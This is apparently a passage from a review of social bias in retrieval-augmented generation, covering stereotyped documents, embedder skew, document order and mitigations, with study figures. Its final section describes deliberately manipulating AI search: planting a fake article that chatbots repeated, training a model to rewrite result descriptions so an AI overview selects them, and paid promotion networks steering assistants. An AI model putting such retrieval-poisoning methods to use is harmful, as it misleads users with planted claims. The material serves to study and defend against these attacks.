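In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) varied the share of unfair documents from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20 points. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on three tasks. The first was BBQ. In the second, the model used student records to predict whether an American student had a high or low reading score. At the 100 percent setting, every girl in the records had a high score and every boy a low one. In the third, the model continued a conversation after reading toxic or harmless dialogue.

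Fairness generally got worse as the share of unfair documents rose, and 20 percent was enough to produce biased answers. The Llama models looked fairer than the GPT models on BBQ and the reading task, but this is weak evidence that they are less biased. Their accuracy on BBQ was below 50 percent, and a model that answers haphazardly doesn't consistently favour any group. They also refused more questions, and the researchers counted refusals as unbiased.

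Unfair documents about one category also affected answers about others. Hu and colleagues combined fair documents about one category, such as race, with unfair documents about another, such as nationality, and compared the results with those from an entirely fair collection. Answers about religion and disability tended to get worse when the unfair documents concerned another category, while answers about physical appearance and socioeconomic status sometimes got better. The pattern differed between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results do not reliably show which categories affect which.

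Zhang and colleagues found spillover too. Their collection covered gender, age, race and religion, but not physical appearance or sexual orientation. When Qwen-7B-Instruct drew on the stereotyped half of the collection, its bias score on ambiguous questions about physical appearance rose from 10.79 to 23.54, while its score on sexual orientation stayed at 5.21. If a firm removes only the sexist passages from its documents, the remaining stereotypes may still make the answers more sexist.

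### Training, prompts and summaries as remedies

Training a model to avoid stereotypes is one possible defence against documents that bring them out. Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely. Each of their 8,000 training dialogues had a less biased and a more biased reply.

The researchers present this training as a promising remedy. For Qwen-7B-Instruct, it lowered the ambiguous score from 10.02 to 6.25 without documents, and from 24.01 to 21.68 with stereotyped ones. The model became less biased to begin with but no harder to influence, since the documents added 13.99 points before the training and 15.43 after it. The increase due to documents did shrink for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 9.03 to 6.64 points, and for Qwen-14B-Instruct, from 6.99 to 5.10.

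Better instructions did not reliably reduce bias. A two-stage prompt that first hid the social attributes and then told the model to ignore stereotypes cut Qwen-7B-Instruct's score from 10.02 to 0.69 when the model had no documents. With stereotyped documents, the same prompt lowered it only from 24.01 to 23.0, and it raised Qwen-14B-Instruct's score from 4.61 to 16.76. But it lowered GPT-3.5's score with documents from 14.53 to zero.

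Summarising the passages before the model reads them worked more consistently. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a neutral summary free of stereotypes, and the scores fell in all four models tested. Qwen-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 24.01 to 18.30, and Qwen-14B-Instruct fell from 4.61 to −3.42, a slight lean the other way. Hu and colleagues asked only for a concise summary, with no mention of bias, and found that this reduced toxicity more than reordering the documents or expanding the search query did.

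A summary probably helps because it drops or softens the sentences that express the stereotype. But a summariser that removes "girls are worse at math" could also remove information an adviser needs, such as a medical leaflet's warning that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy. Neither study measured this risk.

### Clean documents and the loss of "I don't know"

Documents can make a model's answers more biased even when the documents themselves are fair. Hu and colleagues compared models that had no documents with models that had only fair ones. Fairness was worse with the documents in all four models on the reading task and in most BBQ categories. The GPT models' answers about age, gender and socioeconomic status were consistently less fair. The models chose "unknown" less often when given documents, and some of the definite answers they gave instead were biased.

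The way the fair documents were made may have contributed. Each was a disambiguated BBQ question with the correct answer attached. In one *BBQ* scenario, a grandmother and her grandson try to book an Uber, and a "fair" document could include the correct answer that the grandmother was the one who struggled. Each document is accurate about its own case, but all of them give a definite answer to the kind of question that appears in the test without the facts needed to answer it. A collection of product terms or treatment rules might not have this effect.

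Models also say "I don't know" less often on ordinary factual questions when they are given documents. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the share fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, and for GPT-4o only from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer more questions when it has the information it needs. But the models often gave wrong answers when the passages lacked that information.

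Unanswerable questions give a cleaner test because the model should decline them with or without documents. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they concerned the future, rested on a false premise or left out essential information ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the American state). Searching raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from roughly 54 to 48 percent.

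One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of that fall. It dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent, while the other eight fell by an average of about 2.5 points and Kimi-K2 did not fall at all. So the effect is much weaker in the larger and more recent models that Xie and colleagues tested. It also depends on what the search finds. Passages indicating that a question has no answer made the models more likely to decline to answer.

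Instructions can reverse the effect. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from its documents was given three true but irrelevant passages. It declined to answer in all 147 runs, even on questions it could otherwise answer. Models decline less reliably when the passages look relevant. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports that a model trained to decline when given random text often failed to do so when the text was related to the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a similar problem in small models given a plausible passage containing a false answer. A stereotype about secretaries is one of these harder cases, because it is related to the question but doesn't show who took the notes.

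Joren and colleagues propose having a second model check whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Combining this check with the answering model's own confidence raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent among the questions the system answered. They did not test this method on social bias, though it seems well suited to questions like the one about the secretary.

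### Ordinary text and step-by-step reasoning

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found the opposite of the earlier studies: retrieval mostly reduced bias. They objected that one-sentence documents are unlike anything a real system would search, and used passages of about 250 words from Wikipedia and from a large sample of web pages. Llama-3-8B-Instruct received the five closest passages and had to fill a blank with one of two words, such as "Hispanic" or "Asian" in a sentence about a chess player. Their score for each sentence is

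$$\text{bias} = \max\{0,\ \log P(s) - \log P(a)\}$$

where *P(s)* is the probability of the stereotyped word and *P(a)* that of the alternative. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.72 means that the stereotyped word is about 15 times as likely. The average scores were:

| | No documents | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Written reasoning first | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

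The score for direct answers fell in nine of ten categories, the exception being socioeconomic status. Asking the model to write out its reasoning step by step before answering made almost no difference by itself, but combining this with retrieval raised the score well above where it started. For Wikipedia, adding the separate effects of the two changes would have predicted a score of about 2.4, a full point below the actual result.

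Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied text dilutes the model's stereotypes, while reasoning makes the model spell out justifications that draw on them. They also cut the written reasoning short at several points and asked the model for an answer each time. The answer often changed as the model was given more of the reasoning, which suggests that the model was using it but does not establish why the average bias rose.

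The scores could also change because the model becomes more or less confident, even if its overall lean stays the same. The scoring rule counts any preference for the counter-stereotyped word as zero, so the score depends on the model's confidence as well as the direction of its lean. If the log difference is +3 in one sentence and −3 in another, the model has no overall lean, but its average score is 1.5. If documents make it less sure and the differences shrink to +1 and −1, the score falls to 0.5 while the lean stays at zero. Reasoning could raise the score by making the model more certain of whichever word it has just argued for.

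### Why the results disagree

The documents' content explains much of the conflict. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that bias fell in some tests and rose in others, with the same models and the same measure. The political questions drew on equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, while the gender questions drew on Wikipedia biographies of historical figures, most of them men. A score of −1 means the answers were always liberal on the political questions or always male on the gender questions.

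| | Retrieved documents | Llama 3.1 8B alone | Llama with one document | Qwen 2.5 7B alone | Qwen with one document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | −0.12 | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Gender | −0.80 | −0.07 | −0.80 | −0.26 | −0.79 |

In each case the answer moved towards the documents. A weighted average reproduces the numbers fairly well:

$$b_{\text{answer}} \approx w\, b_{\text{documents}} + (1 - w)\, b_{\text{model}}$$

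with *w* at about 0.7 for the political questions and close to 1 for gender. On this account, retrieval reduces bias when the documents are more balanced than the model and increases it when they are less balanced. Zhang and colleagues' stereotyped sentences were far more slanted than their models. Parihar and Cheng's web pages mostly had nothing to do with the stereotype in question, and their model was strongly biased to begin with.

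The choice of measure also matters for the two other models in the 2026 study. Without documents, Mistral 7B refused 65.5 percent of the political questions, and its score was −0.225 with each refusal counted as zero. With one document, it refused none and scored −0.32, which looks like more bias. But among the questions it answered, its lean shrank from about −0.65 to −0.32. The document made Mistral's political answers more balanced, but it made the model's overall output more liberal because Mistral answered questions it had previously refused.

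Both ways of counting are valid. A client who used to hear "it depends" and now hears a slanted recommendation is worse off, even if the recommendations have become less slanted on average. Parihar and Cheng's main test could not detect this harm because it made the model choose between two words, with no "unknown" option. BBQ can detect it, which is one reason studies that use BBQ find more harm.

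The choice of model also matters. On Parihar and Cheng's own fill-in-the-blank test, the same documents made Mistral-7B slightly *more* biased, raising its score from 1.41 to 1.47 with Wikipedia and 1.56 with web pages. They ran each experiment once and give no margins of error, so this small change may be chance. Llama's drop of about 0.4 is less likely to be chance because it is larger and similar for both collections, but repeated runs would settle the question.

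Model size is a weaker explanation for the conflicting results. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was about as susceptible to stereotyped sentences as the 7-billion-parameter one, so small size can't explain the harm. Parihar and Cheng tested only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether large models would benefit from ordinary text as Llama-3-8B did.

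### Newer models and real advisory documents

Most of the models in these bias experiments are old. GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and the first Llama models date from 2023 or earlier, and Llama 3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The newest, o4-mini, is from 2025. It still became more biased when given stereotyped sentences, but it answered about 96 percent of the disambiguated questions correctly whatever it had read. Even the 2026 study of political and gender questions used models from 2024. The closest to a test of 2026 models is Ross and Lo's experiment with investment advice and web search, which left out gender.

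A bigger gap is that none of these experiments used documents such as clinical guidelines, loan terms or product sheets. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey, notes that medicine lacks large collections of questions and answers labelled for bias, and that most evaluations rely on small sets of hand-written cases. Even tests that include medicine may have little to do with advice. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has medicine among its nine topics, but the documents it searches are biographies, and its medical questions are about things like who died of a stroke.

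BBQ also asks about characters in a story, whereas an adviser talks to the person concerned. Documents can create an advice gap only if they differ between clients or affect clients differently. With small models, the documents do differ. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that changing a demographic detail in the question produced a fairness violation at the search stage in 28.5 percent of tests.

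Real advisory documents could make a model's answers more or less biased. A guideline that sets one threshold for every patient supplies the kind of fact that protected most models from bias on the disambiguated questions. A product brochure that portrays retired women as anxious savers is closer to Zhang and colleagues' stereotyped sentences, and it would most affect the advice given to a client who had not said how much risk she wanted to take.

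## How does the search step decide whose information reaches the model?

The search step scores every document on how well it fits the question and passes only the few highest-scoring ones to the model. A slight difference in scores can therefore decide which evidence a client's advice is based on.

### Matching words and matching meanings

Word-matching methods such as BM25 add up a weight for each word that the question and the document share. Rare words count for more. In a simple version, the weight of a word *t* is

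$$\text{weight}(t) = \ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection and *nₜ* the number that contain the word. (BM25 also adjusts for how often the word appears and how long the document is.) Suppose 800 of 1,000 documents contain "savings" and 50 contain "woman". The weights are 0.22 and 3.00, so a shared "woman" adds over 13 times as much to the score as a shared "savings". A client who begins "I am a woman" may mean it only as background, but it becomes one of the heaviest words in her search.

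Embedding search compares lists of numbers instead of words, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the first measures how strongly a text concerns playwrights, and the second its association with women (positive) or men (negative). A biography of a male playwright is at (0.90, −0.44) and one of a female playwright at (0.90, 0.44). The question "Who is a famous playwright?" mentions no gender, but if the embedder learned from texts in which most famous playwrights were men, it may place the question at (1.00, −0.02). The man's biography then scores 0.907 and the woman's 0.889. A system that retrieves one document returns the man's every time, much as greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, even when its lead is small.

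Kim and colleagues measured this kind of bias on a small collection of documents written by GPT-4o, with two about men and two about women for each question. On a scale from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women), the embedder GTE-base scored −0.52. If each top document was about only one gender, that score means about 76 percent were about men. The embedder may not account for all of this bias, because GPT-4o may have picked men who were more famous than the women or described the men in words closer to the questions.

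Some embedders are more biased than others. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) compared several for use in law enforcement searches and concluded that organisations can reduce bias cheaply through their choice of embedder.

### How a client's details enter the search

A client's identity can affect the search even if the client never mentions it. Some systems add a stored profile to the question, or have a language model turn the conversation into a search query. If a client types "Should I move my pension?", the software might search for "pension transfer, divorced woman, 58". A client with a different profile who typed the same words would get a different query and possibly different documents.

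An operator can prevent this by giving the search less information than the model. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used this setup for a different reason. Its retriever was a small model, so it received only the question and two candidate answers, while the larger language model received the full instructions. An adviser could also leave gender out of the search query. But a search that left out a patient's pregnancy could miss a warning she needs, so the operator would have to decide which details are relevant to which questions.

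Changing the query also can't remove every bias. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases in how a query and a document interact from biases in how the embedder represents the document itself. Software usually computes the documents' numbers before any client asks a question. An embedder might place guides written for women further from every question about investing. Removing "woman" from the query would then give both clients the same documents, but guides for women would still rank low.

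### A linear model of skew

Suppose a system retrieves one document per question. In a share *s* of cases the model takes the document's side, and in the rest it answers as if it had read nothing. If the documents have skew *E* and the model alone has skew *L*, the system's skew is *sE* + (1 − *s*)*L*. This is the weighted average that roughly fitted the political and gender results in the previous section. Kim and colleagues use a looser version:

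$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon$$

Here *R* is the skew of the whole system, and the sensitivity *s* is the change in *R* when *E* rises by one. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as documents irrelevant to the question, and is not just random noise. If the weighted average were exactly right, ε would equal −*sL*, a constant offset that an operator could find only by running the whole system.

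Setting *R* to zero gives the document skew that would make the system neutral:

$$E^{*} = -\frac{L + \varepsilon}{s}$$

Let 1 stand for always conservative and −1 for always liberal. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and *L* + ε is −0.3. With a neutral embedder, *E* is zero and *R* is −0.3, so 35 percent of the answers are conservative and 65 percent are liberal. For the system to be neutral, *E* must be 0.6, which means the embedder retrieves conservative documents for 80 percent of the questions. A neutral embedder makes the system neutral only if *L* + ε is zero.

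Sometimes no embedder can make the answers neutral. If *s* were 0.2, the required *E* would be 1.5, but *E* cannot exceed 1. Even if every document were conservative, the answers would still lean slightly liberal, at −0.1.

The equation can also split an advice gap into two parts. If women and men have the same *s*, the difference between their skews is

$$R_w - R_m = s\,(E_w - E_m) + (L_w + \varepsilon_w) - (L_m + \varepsilon_m)$$

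The first term is the part due to different documents. Suppose an adviser recommends either a cautious fund (side 1) or a growth fund (side 2), and *s* is 0.5. If 60 percent of the documents retrieved for women and 45 percent of those retrieved for men favour the cautious fund, *E* is 0.20 for women and −0.10 for men. The documents then add 0.15 to the difference in skew, or 7.5 percentage points to the share of women told to choose the cautious fund. Kim and colleagues tested the equation on neutral questions, not on pairs of clients, so applying it here is an extrapolation.

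### Tests on 240 systems

To test whether the relationship is linear, Kim and colleagues needed embedders with many different skews. They trained some copies of GTE-base to score documents about women higher than documents about men, and others to score documents with conservative views higher than documents with liberal views. By varying the length and extent of the training, they produced 120 embedders, 60 for each subject. They picked 20 for each subject, spread across the range of skews, and paired each of these 40 embedders with six language models, which made 240 systems. Each system retrieved one document per question. The gender questions asked for the name of a public figure, and the political questions offered a liberal and a conservative answer.

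The relationship was roughly linear for all six models. In the table, "before" is the system's skew with the original embedder, whose own skew was −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics. *E\** is the document skew at which the system became neutral. The *s* values are rough estimates, calculated as the slope of the line through those two points.

| Model | Gender: before | *E\** | *s* | Politics: before | *E\** | *s* |
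|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | 0.38 | 0.98 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.95 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.64 | 0.32 | 1.12 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.66 | 0.38 | 1.05 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the embedder had to be biased in the opposite direction from the original system to balance the answers. For gender, about two thirds of the retrieved documents had to be about women before the models named men and women equally often.

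The documents influenced the models' answers more on gender than on politics, although by these estimates the difference is small for the two larger Llama models. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about pronouns and occupations, but not about which public figures to name. The form of the questions may matter as much as this training. A model that has to name someone can copy a name from the biography it has just read, whereas a document about the minimum wage may not make clear which of two statements to choose.

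A model with a strong lean can still be easy to influence. Without documents, Mistral had a political skew of −0.81 and Gemma 2 27B had none, yet Mistral responded far more to the documents it was given. The worst case is a strong lean combined with low sensitivity to documents. Kim and colleagues found this combination in Qwen 2 7B, whose political skew they could not remove with any embedder.

The political results are also less certain because a document's political leaning is hard to judge. The researchers labeled the documents with GPT-4o mini, which agreed with human judges 60 percent of the time on a small test set. The judges agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time.

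The required skew depends on the language model, so it can change when an operator upgrades. Suppose a company tunes its embedder to make Mistral politically neutral, at an *E* of 0.53, and then switches to Llama 3.1 405B. The estimates in the table predict a skew of 1.00 × (0.53 − 0.04) = 0.49 towards conservative answers. With the original embedder, Llama skewed liberal by about the same amount. Kim and colleagues offer no way to find the right embedder without testing it on sample questions.

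Correcting the embedder had little effect on search quality. On seven standard search tests, the original scored 0.526 on a measure of whether the top document was relevant. The embedders corrected for gender scored 0.519 to 0.528, and those corrected for politics scored 0.481 to 0.526. The linear pattern also held with a second embedder and with other document collections.

Choosing at random among the top few documents is simpler than retraining an embedder, but it did not noticeably change the skew, because most of the top eight documents were about men or leaned liberal. By contrast, *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) reports that more varied retrieval reduced demographic bias in a clinical system, with some loss of accuracy. Random choice can reduce skew only if the other candidates lean less, on average, than the top-ranked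 documents.

### Opposite skews on different topics

A correction that works on average can make bias worse on some topics. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, researchers asked a system which of two people, a man and a woman, fitted a description that applied to both. The system could answer "both", and the researchers measured how much more often it named only the man than only the woman. It favoured men on questions about actors and filmmakers and women on questions about human rights. Across five topics the differences averaged −0.0004, which looks neutral, but their average size, ignoring direction, was 0.0175, or 1.75 percentage points.

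Correcting the retriever with Kim and colleagues' method hardly changed the average size across all nine topics, which went from 0.0169 to 0.0162. The correction moved most topics in the same direction, including those that needed to move the other way. Correcting the retriever separately for each topic reduced the average to 0.0118.

Training a separate reranker for each topic worked best, at 0.0083. To build the training data, the researchers gave the language model one document at a time, asked the question five times, and recorded whom it named. The reranker then learned to move up documents that led the model to name the gender it usually named less often on that topic. This method ranks documents by their effect on the answer, which can differ from what they are about.

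In these tests, the search found the woman's article more often than the man's on eight of the nine topics, but the answers favoured men on four of those eight. Overall, the answers favoured the person whose article the search found more often on four of the nine topics, and on five of nine in a second dataset, which is about what chance would produce.

*Towards FairRAG* (2026) reports the opposite. Across several ranking methods, the balance of groups in the answers closely followed the balance in the retrieved documents, and the paper concludes that retrieval is the main source of bias. The linear model is consistent with both results. Answers follow the documents closely when *s* is high and the language model's own lean stays constant. In the topic study, the differences were small and the language model's own lean may have varied by topic, so the documents predicted the answers poorly.

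### Several documents and their order

Advisory systems usually retrieve several documents, and a model may rely more on some positions in the list than on others. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives each position *p* its own weight:

$$R = \sum_{p=1}^{k} w_p E_p + L + \varepsilon$$

Here *k* is the number of documents, *Eₚ* the average skew of the documents in position *p*, and *wₚ* the model's sensitivity to that position.

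The order of the documents can change *R* a great deal. Suppose the weights for the first, second and third documents are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and *L* + ε is −0.2. If every question gets a conservative document followed by two liberal ones, *R* is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. If the same conservative document comes last, *R* is −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.7. An auditor who recorded which documents the system retrieved, but not their order, would see no difference between the two cases.

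To estimate the weights, the researchers kept separate document collections for the two sides and controlled how often the document in each position came from each collection. They tried 36 combinations of position skews with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. For each combination, they asked the model 200 political or 220 gender questions. They then fitted the equation to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict the results for the rest.

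Four models, two subjects and three list lengths made 24 settings. The abstract reports success at predicting unseen configurations in 17 of them, but the paper does not define success. For politics, the equation explained between 90 and 99 percent of the variation in system skew, with an average error of 0.03 to 0.08. For gender, it explained about 99 percent with two documents, but only 40 percent for Gemma with five. Gemma refused more than half of the gender questions when given five documents in the ordinary way, which may be why the linear equation fitted its results so badly.

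The unseen configurations were new mixtures of documents for the same questions. In another test with different political questions, the weights showed a similar pattern, and mixtures that the equation predicted to be neutral still produced less skew than ordinary retrieval.

Llama gave the most weight to early documents for both politics and gender. Qwen weighted all positions about equally for politics but gave more weight to later ones for gender. Each document had less influence in a longer list, and a few positions had negative weights, where a document pushed the answers away from its own side. The equation adds up the documents' separate effects, so it cannot explain how two documents might interact to produce negative weights.

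### Trading relevance for balance

The same study uses the fitted equation to choose documents, with a method called FARO. It looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted skew within 0.1 of zero. Each candidate document gets an adjusted score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{relevance} - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\, w_p\, a$$

Here *a* is 1 or −1 depending on the document's side, |*Q*| is the number of questions, and μ sets the strength and direction of the correction. For each value of μ, an algorithm finds the best arrangement of documents for every question. FARO tries 81 values of μ and keeps the most relevant result that meets the limit.

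For example, suppose a system leans liberal and retrieves one document for each of 200 questions. If μ is −20 and the position weight is 0.5, the score of every conservative document rises by 0.05 and that of every liberal one falls by 0.05. On a question where the best liberal document has a relevance of 0.88 and the best conservative one 0.82, the adjusted scores are 0.83 and 0.87, so the system retrieves the conservative document. On another question, where the relevances are 0.95 and 0.80, the adjusted scores are 0.90 and 0.85, so it still retrieves the liberal one. FARO therefore switches documents on the questions where doing so reduces relevance the least.

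The table gives some of the results. A relevance of 1 means that the system kept the most relevant documents, and 0 means that it used the least relevant of the 20 candidates.

| Setting | Skew before | Skew after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, politics, 2 documents | −0.260 | −0.040 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, politics, 3 documents | −0.470 | 0.050 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, politics, 2 documents | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.00 |
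| Llama, gender, 2 documents | −0.800 | 0.018 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, gender, 5 documents | −0.418 | −0.250 | 0.97 |

The measured skew ended within the limit in 17 of the 24 settings, which may be what the abstract's figure refers to. In Gemma's political answers, FARO changed almost nothing because the equation wrongly predicted that the skew was already small enough. Correcting gender skew generally reduced relevance more because most of the biographies were about men, leaving fewer relevant documents about women to choose from.

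Relevance here means how similar the numbers representing a question are to the numbers representing a document. The questions had no single right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether less relevant documents made the answers worse. A system that refused every question would also meet the limit, because refusals count as zero.

FARO adjusts the documents to offset the model's lean. *Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both the documents and the answer. Its reranker first builds a list that stays close to a target mix of groups at every point, so that one group cannot take all the early positions. If the target is half and half, the first two documents should include one from each group, and so should the next two. A second step measures the skew that remains in the list, and a third makes small changes to the model's token scores to compensate. When tested on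 classifying people's occupations, this method gave the smallest difference between groups of the methods compared and largely preserved performance. But if the third step responds only to skew left in the documents, it would not correct the model's own lean when the list is perfectly balanced.

### Who gains accuracy from retrieval

Retrieval can improve average accuracy without helping every group. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct which of two people was relevant to a topic. They tested 4,800 pairs for each type of question, both with and without five retrieved passages.

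| Correct answer | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Either person, or both | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| The woman only | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| The man only | 47.9% | 48.0% |
| Neither | 51.9% | 21.6% |

The documents lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the woman was the right answer and left it unchanged when the man was. The 4,800 pairs of questions covered only 48 topics, so they are not independent, and the difference is less certain than their number would suggest. The difference also isn't inevitable, since accuracy was 48.4 percent for women and 47.7 percent for men when the researchers compressed the retrieved passages before the model read them. The much larger fall in the last row fits the earlier finding that models given documents are less likely to reject all the definite answers.

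Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, compared how much retrieval helped with different kinds of subject. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B wrote short Wikipedia articles when given the titles, or titles when given the articles, with and without ten retrieved documents. The researchers grouped the subjects by popularity, age, the age of the article, and the first letter of the title, and scored each text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the original (a measure called ROUGE-L).

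Retrieval raised the average score, but some groups gained up to 36.7 points more than others. This largest difference was between popularity groups when Gemma wrote titles for geography articles using BM25. It doesn't seem unfair, because retrieval helped a group that had been doing badly and narrowed the gap between the best and worst popularity groups from 24.8 points to 13.9. For gains to differ by 36.7 points, the group that gained more must have gone from at least 22.8 points behind the other to at least 11.9 points ahead.

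Article writing gives better evidence of harm. When Gemma wrote geography articles, BM25 increased the gap between popularity groups from 8.3 to 20.8 points. But grouping the same articles by the first letter of their titles also produced gaps of about 9 to 12 points with retrieval. The first letter should hardly matter, so much of the popularity gap may be chance, especially with only 144 geography questions divided among four groups.

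These groups are kinds of subject, not client, but they matter for advice if different clients ask about different subjects. A client who has a rare disease or lives in a little-known town might gain less from retrieval than someone with a common question, but neither study tested this.

Who wrote a document may matter too. Dehghan and McDonald cite an experiment by Abdolghasemi and colleagues in which telling a model whether a human or an AI had written each document could bias it towards the human-written ones. That effect arises when the model reads labelled documents, so it does not show whether a retriever, which compares only the texts, ranks machine-written documents higher or lower.

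### When equal representation is the wrong target

Suppose that 95 of 100 sound studies find that a drug works and five find no benefit. Balancing the search so that it returned one study from each side would make the advice worse, because it would make researchers appear evenly divided.

This objection is right about questions of fact, and the researchers behind FARO accept it. They chose questions for which both answers were equally plausible, and they say that equal frequencies are not a general requirement. For a medical question with a known answer, the right test is accuracy. For a choice with no single right answer, an operator could aim for a skew *T* other than zero, and the linear model gives the document skew it would need:

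$$E = \frac{T - L - \varepsilon}{s}$$

In the earlier example, *s* was 0.5 and *L* + ε was −0.3, so even a modest target of 0.2 would require every retrieved document to come from side 1.

A collection can be lopsided even when the evidence is not. Fifty web pages may repeat one weak study, and a collection of biographies may be mostly about men because fewer people wrote about women. Someone who wants the search to reflect the weight of evidence has to judge the quality and independence of the sources, because similarity scores and document counts measure neither.

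The objection is also a weak argument against removing differences in the evidence that clients receive. If 95 of 100 studies of a drug are favourable, a man and a woman who ask about it can both receive evidence in that proportion. If his search returns one of the 95 and hers returns one of the other five, the overall balance of the evidence does not justify the difference. The difference might be justified if those five were the studies that had enrolled women.

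## Can someone tilt the retrieved evidence on purpose?

The skews described so far were unintended, but people can also create them deliberately. A fund company can publish web pages for AI search to find. An attacker can slip documents into a bank's private collection. The bank that operates the adviser can favour its own products or a sponsor's. Each controls a different part of the system, so a defence against one may not work against another.

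### Outsiders who write for AI search

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a made-up article on his own website ranking himself first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above its search results) were repeating the claim, according to CleanTechnica's *hacking ai in simple ways to spread misinformation* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had acted on a tip that a blog post might be enough to do this. The trick worked partly because few other pages covered the topic. The same could happen with questions about a small pension provider or an obscure supplement, which few pages answer.

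Smirnov (2026), in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, tested whether the wording of a search result affects its chance of being selected. In his simulated overview, a language model received the addresses, titles and short descriptions of 7 to 10 real results for a shopping query and picked the three it judged most relevant. He ran each of 90 queries in seven variations, changing details such as the order of the results. For 48 queries, the same result was among the three every time, which random picking would produce for fewer than two. He takes this as evidence of bias, though a system that reliably recognised the best page would also keep picking it.

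Next, he trained a small model to rewrite one result's description, rewarding it when the overview picked that result. On 90 new queries, the overview picked results more often when they had rewritten descriptions. For example, it hadn't picked a Walmart page about Starbucks gift cards in any of the seven variations, but it did after the rewrite. The training worked against three small OpenAI models but failed against GPT-5 mini, perhaps because that model relied more on web addresses than on descriptions.

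This experiment tested which sources a model picks, not the advice it then gives. It also assumed that the search would return the rewritten page. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for the same assumption, because rewriting a page can change whether the search finds it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, studied a commercial operation of this kind in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a firm that sells visibility in AI answers, then looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 1,985 accounts on three publishing platforms and classified 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid promotion. Among the articles for lesser-known brands, 17 percent promoted health products and 14 percent financial services. The accounts have few followers, with a median of nine on the platform Bilibili. An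 assistant cited one article that told patients to choose a particular brand of liver supplement and keep taking it.

The researchers then asked nine assistants buyers' questions. Accounts in the network had written 4.5 percent of the 1,580 pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 7.2 percent if likely copies on other sites are counted, and to 20 percent if every page that named the client is counted, although some of those pages are genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant Wenxin had the highest share by the strictest count, at 18 percent.

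In a second set of questions, eight of the assistants named the network's client in 52 percent of answers and the leading brand in 68 percent. It is unclear how much the articles contributed, because clients with more articles were not named more often, and some clients have independent coverage that could have earned them a mention anyway. Tang and colleagues describe a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast from March 2026 that gives better evidence of cause. It showed a promotion service getting major assistants to recommend a nonexistent product as the best in its category within days. The product had no reputation of its own that could explain the recommendations.

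### Documents planted in a private collection

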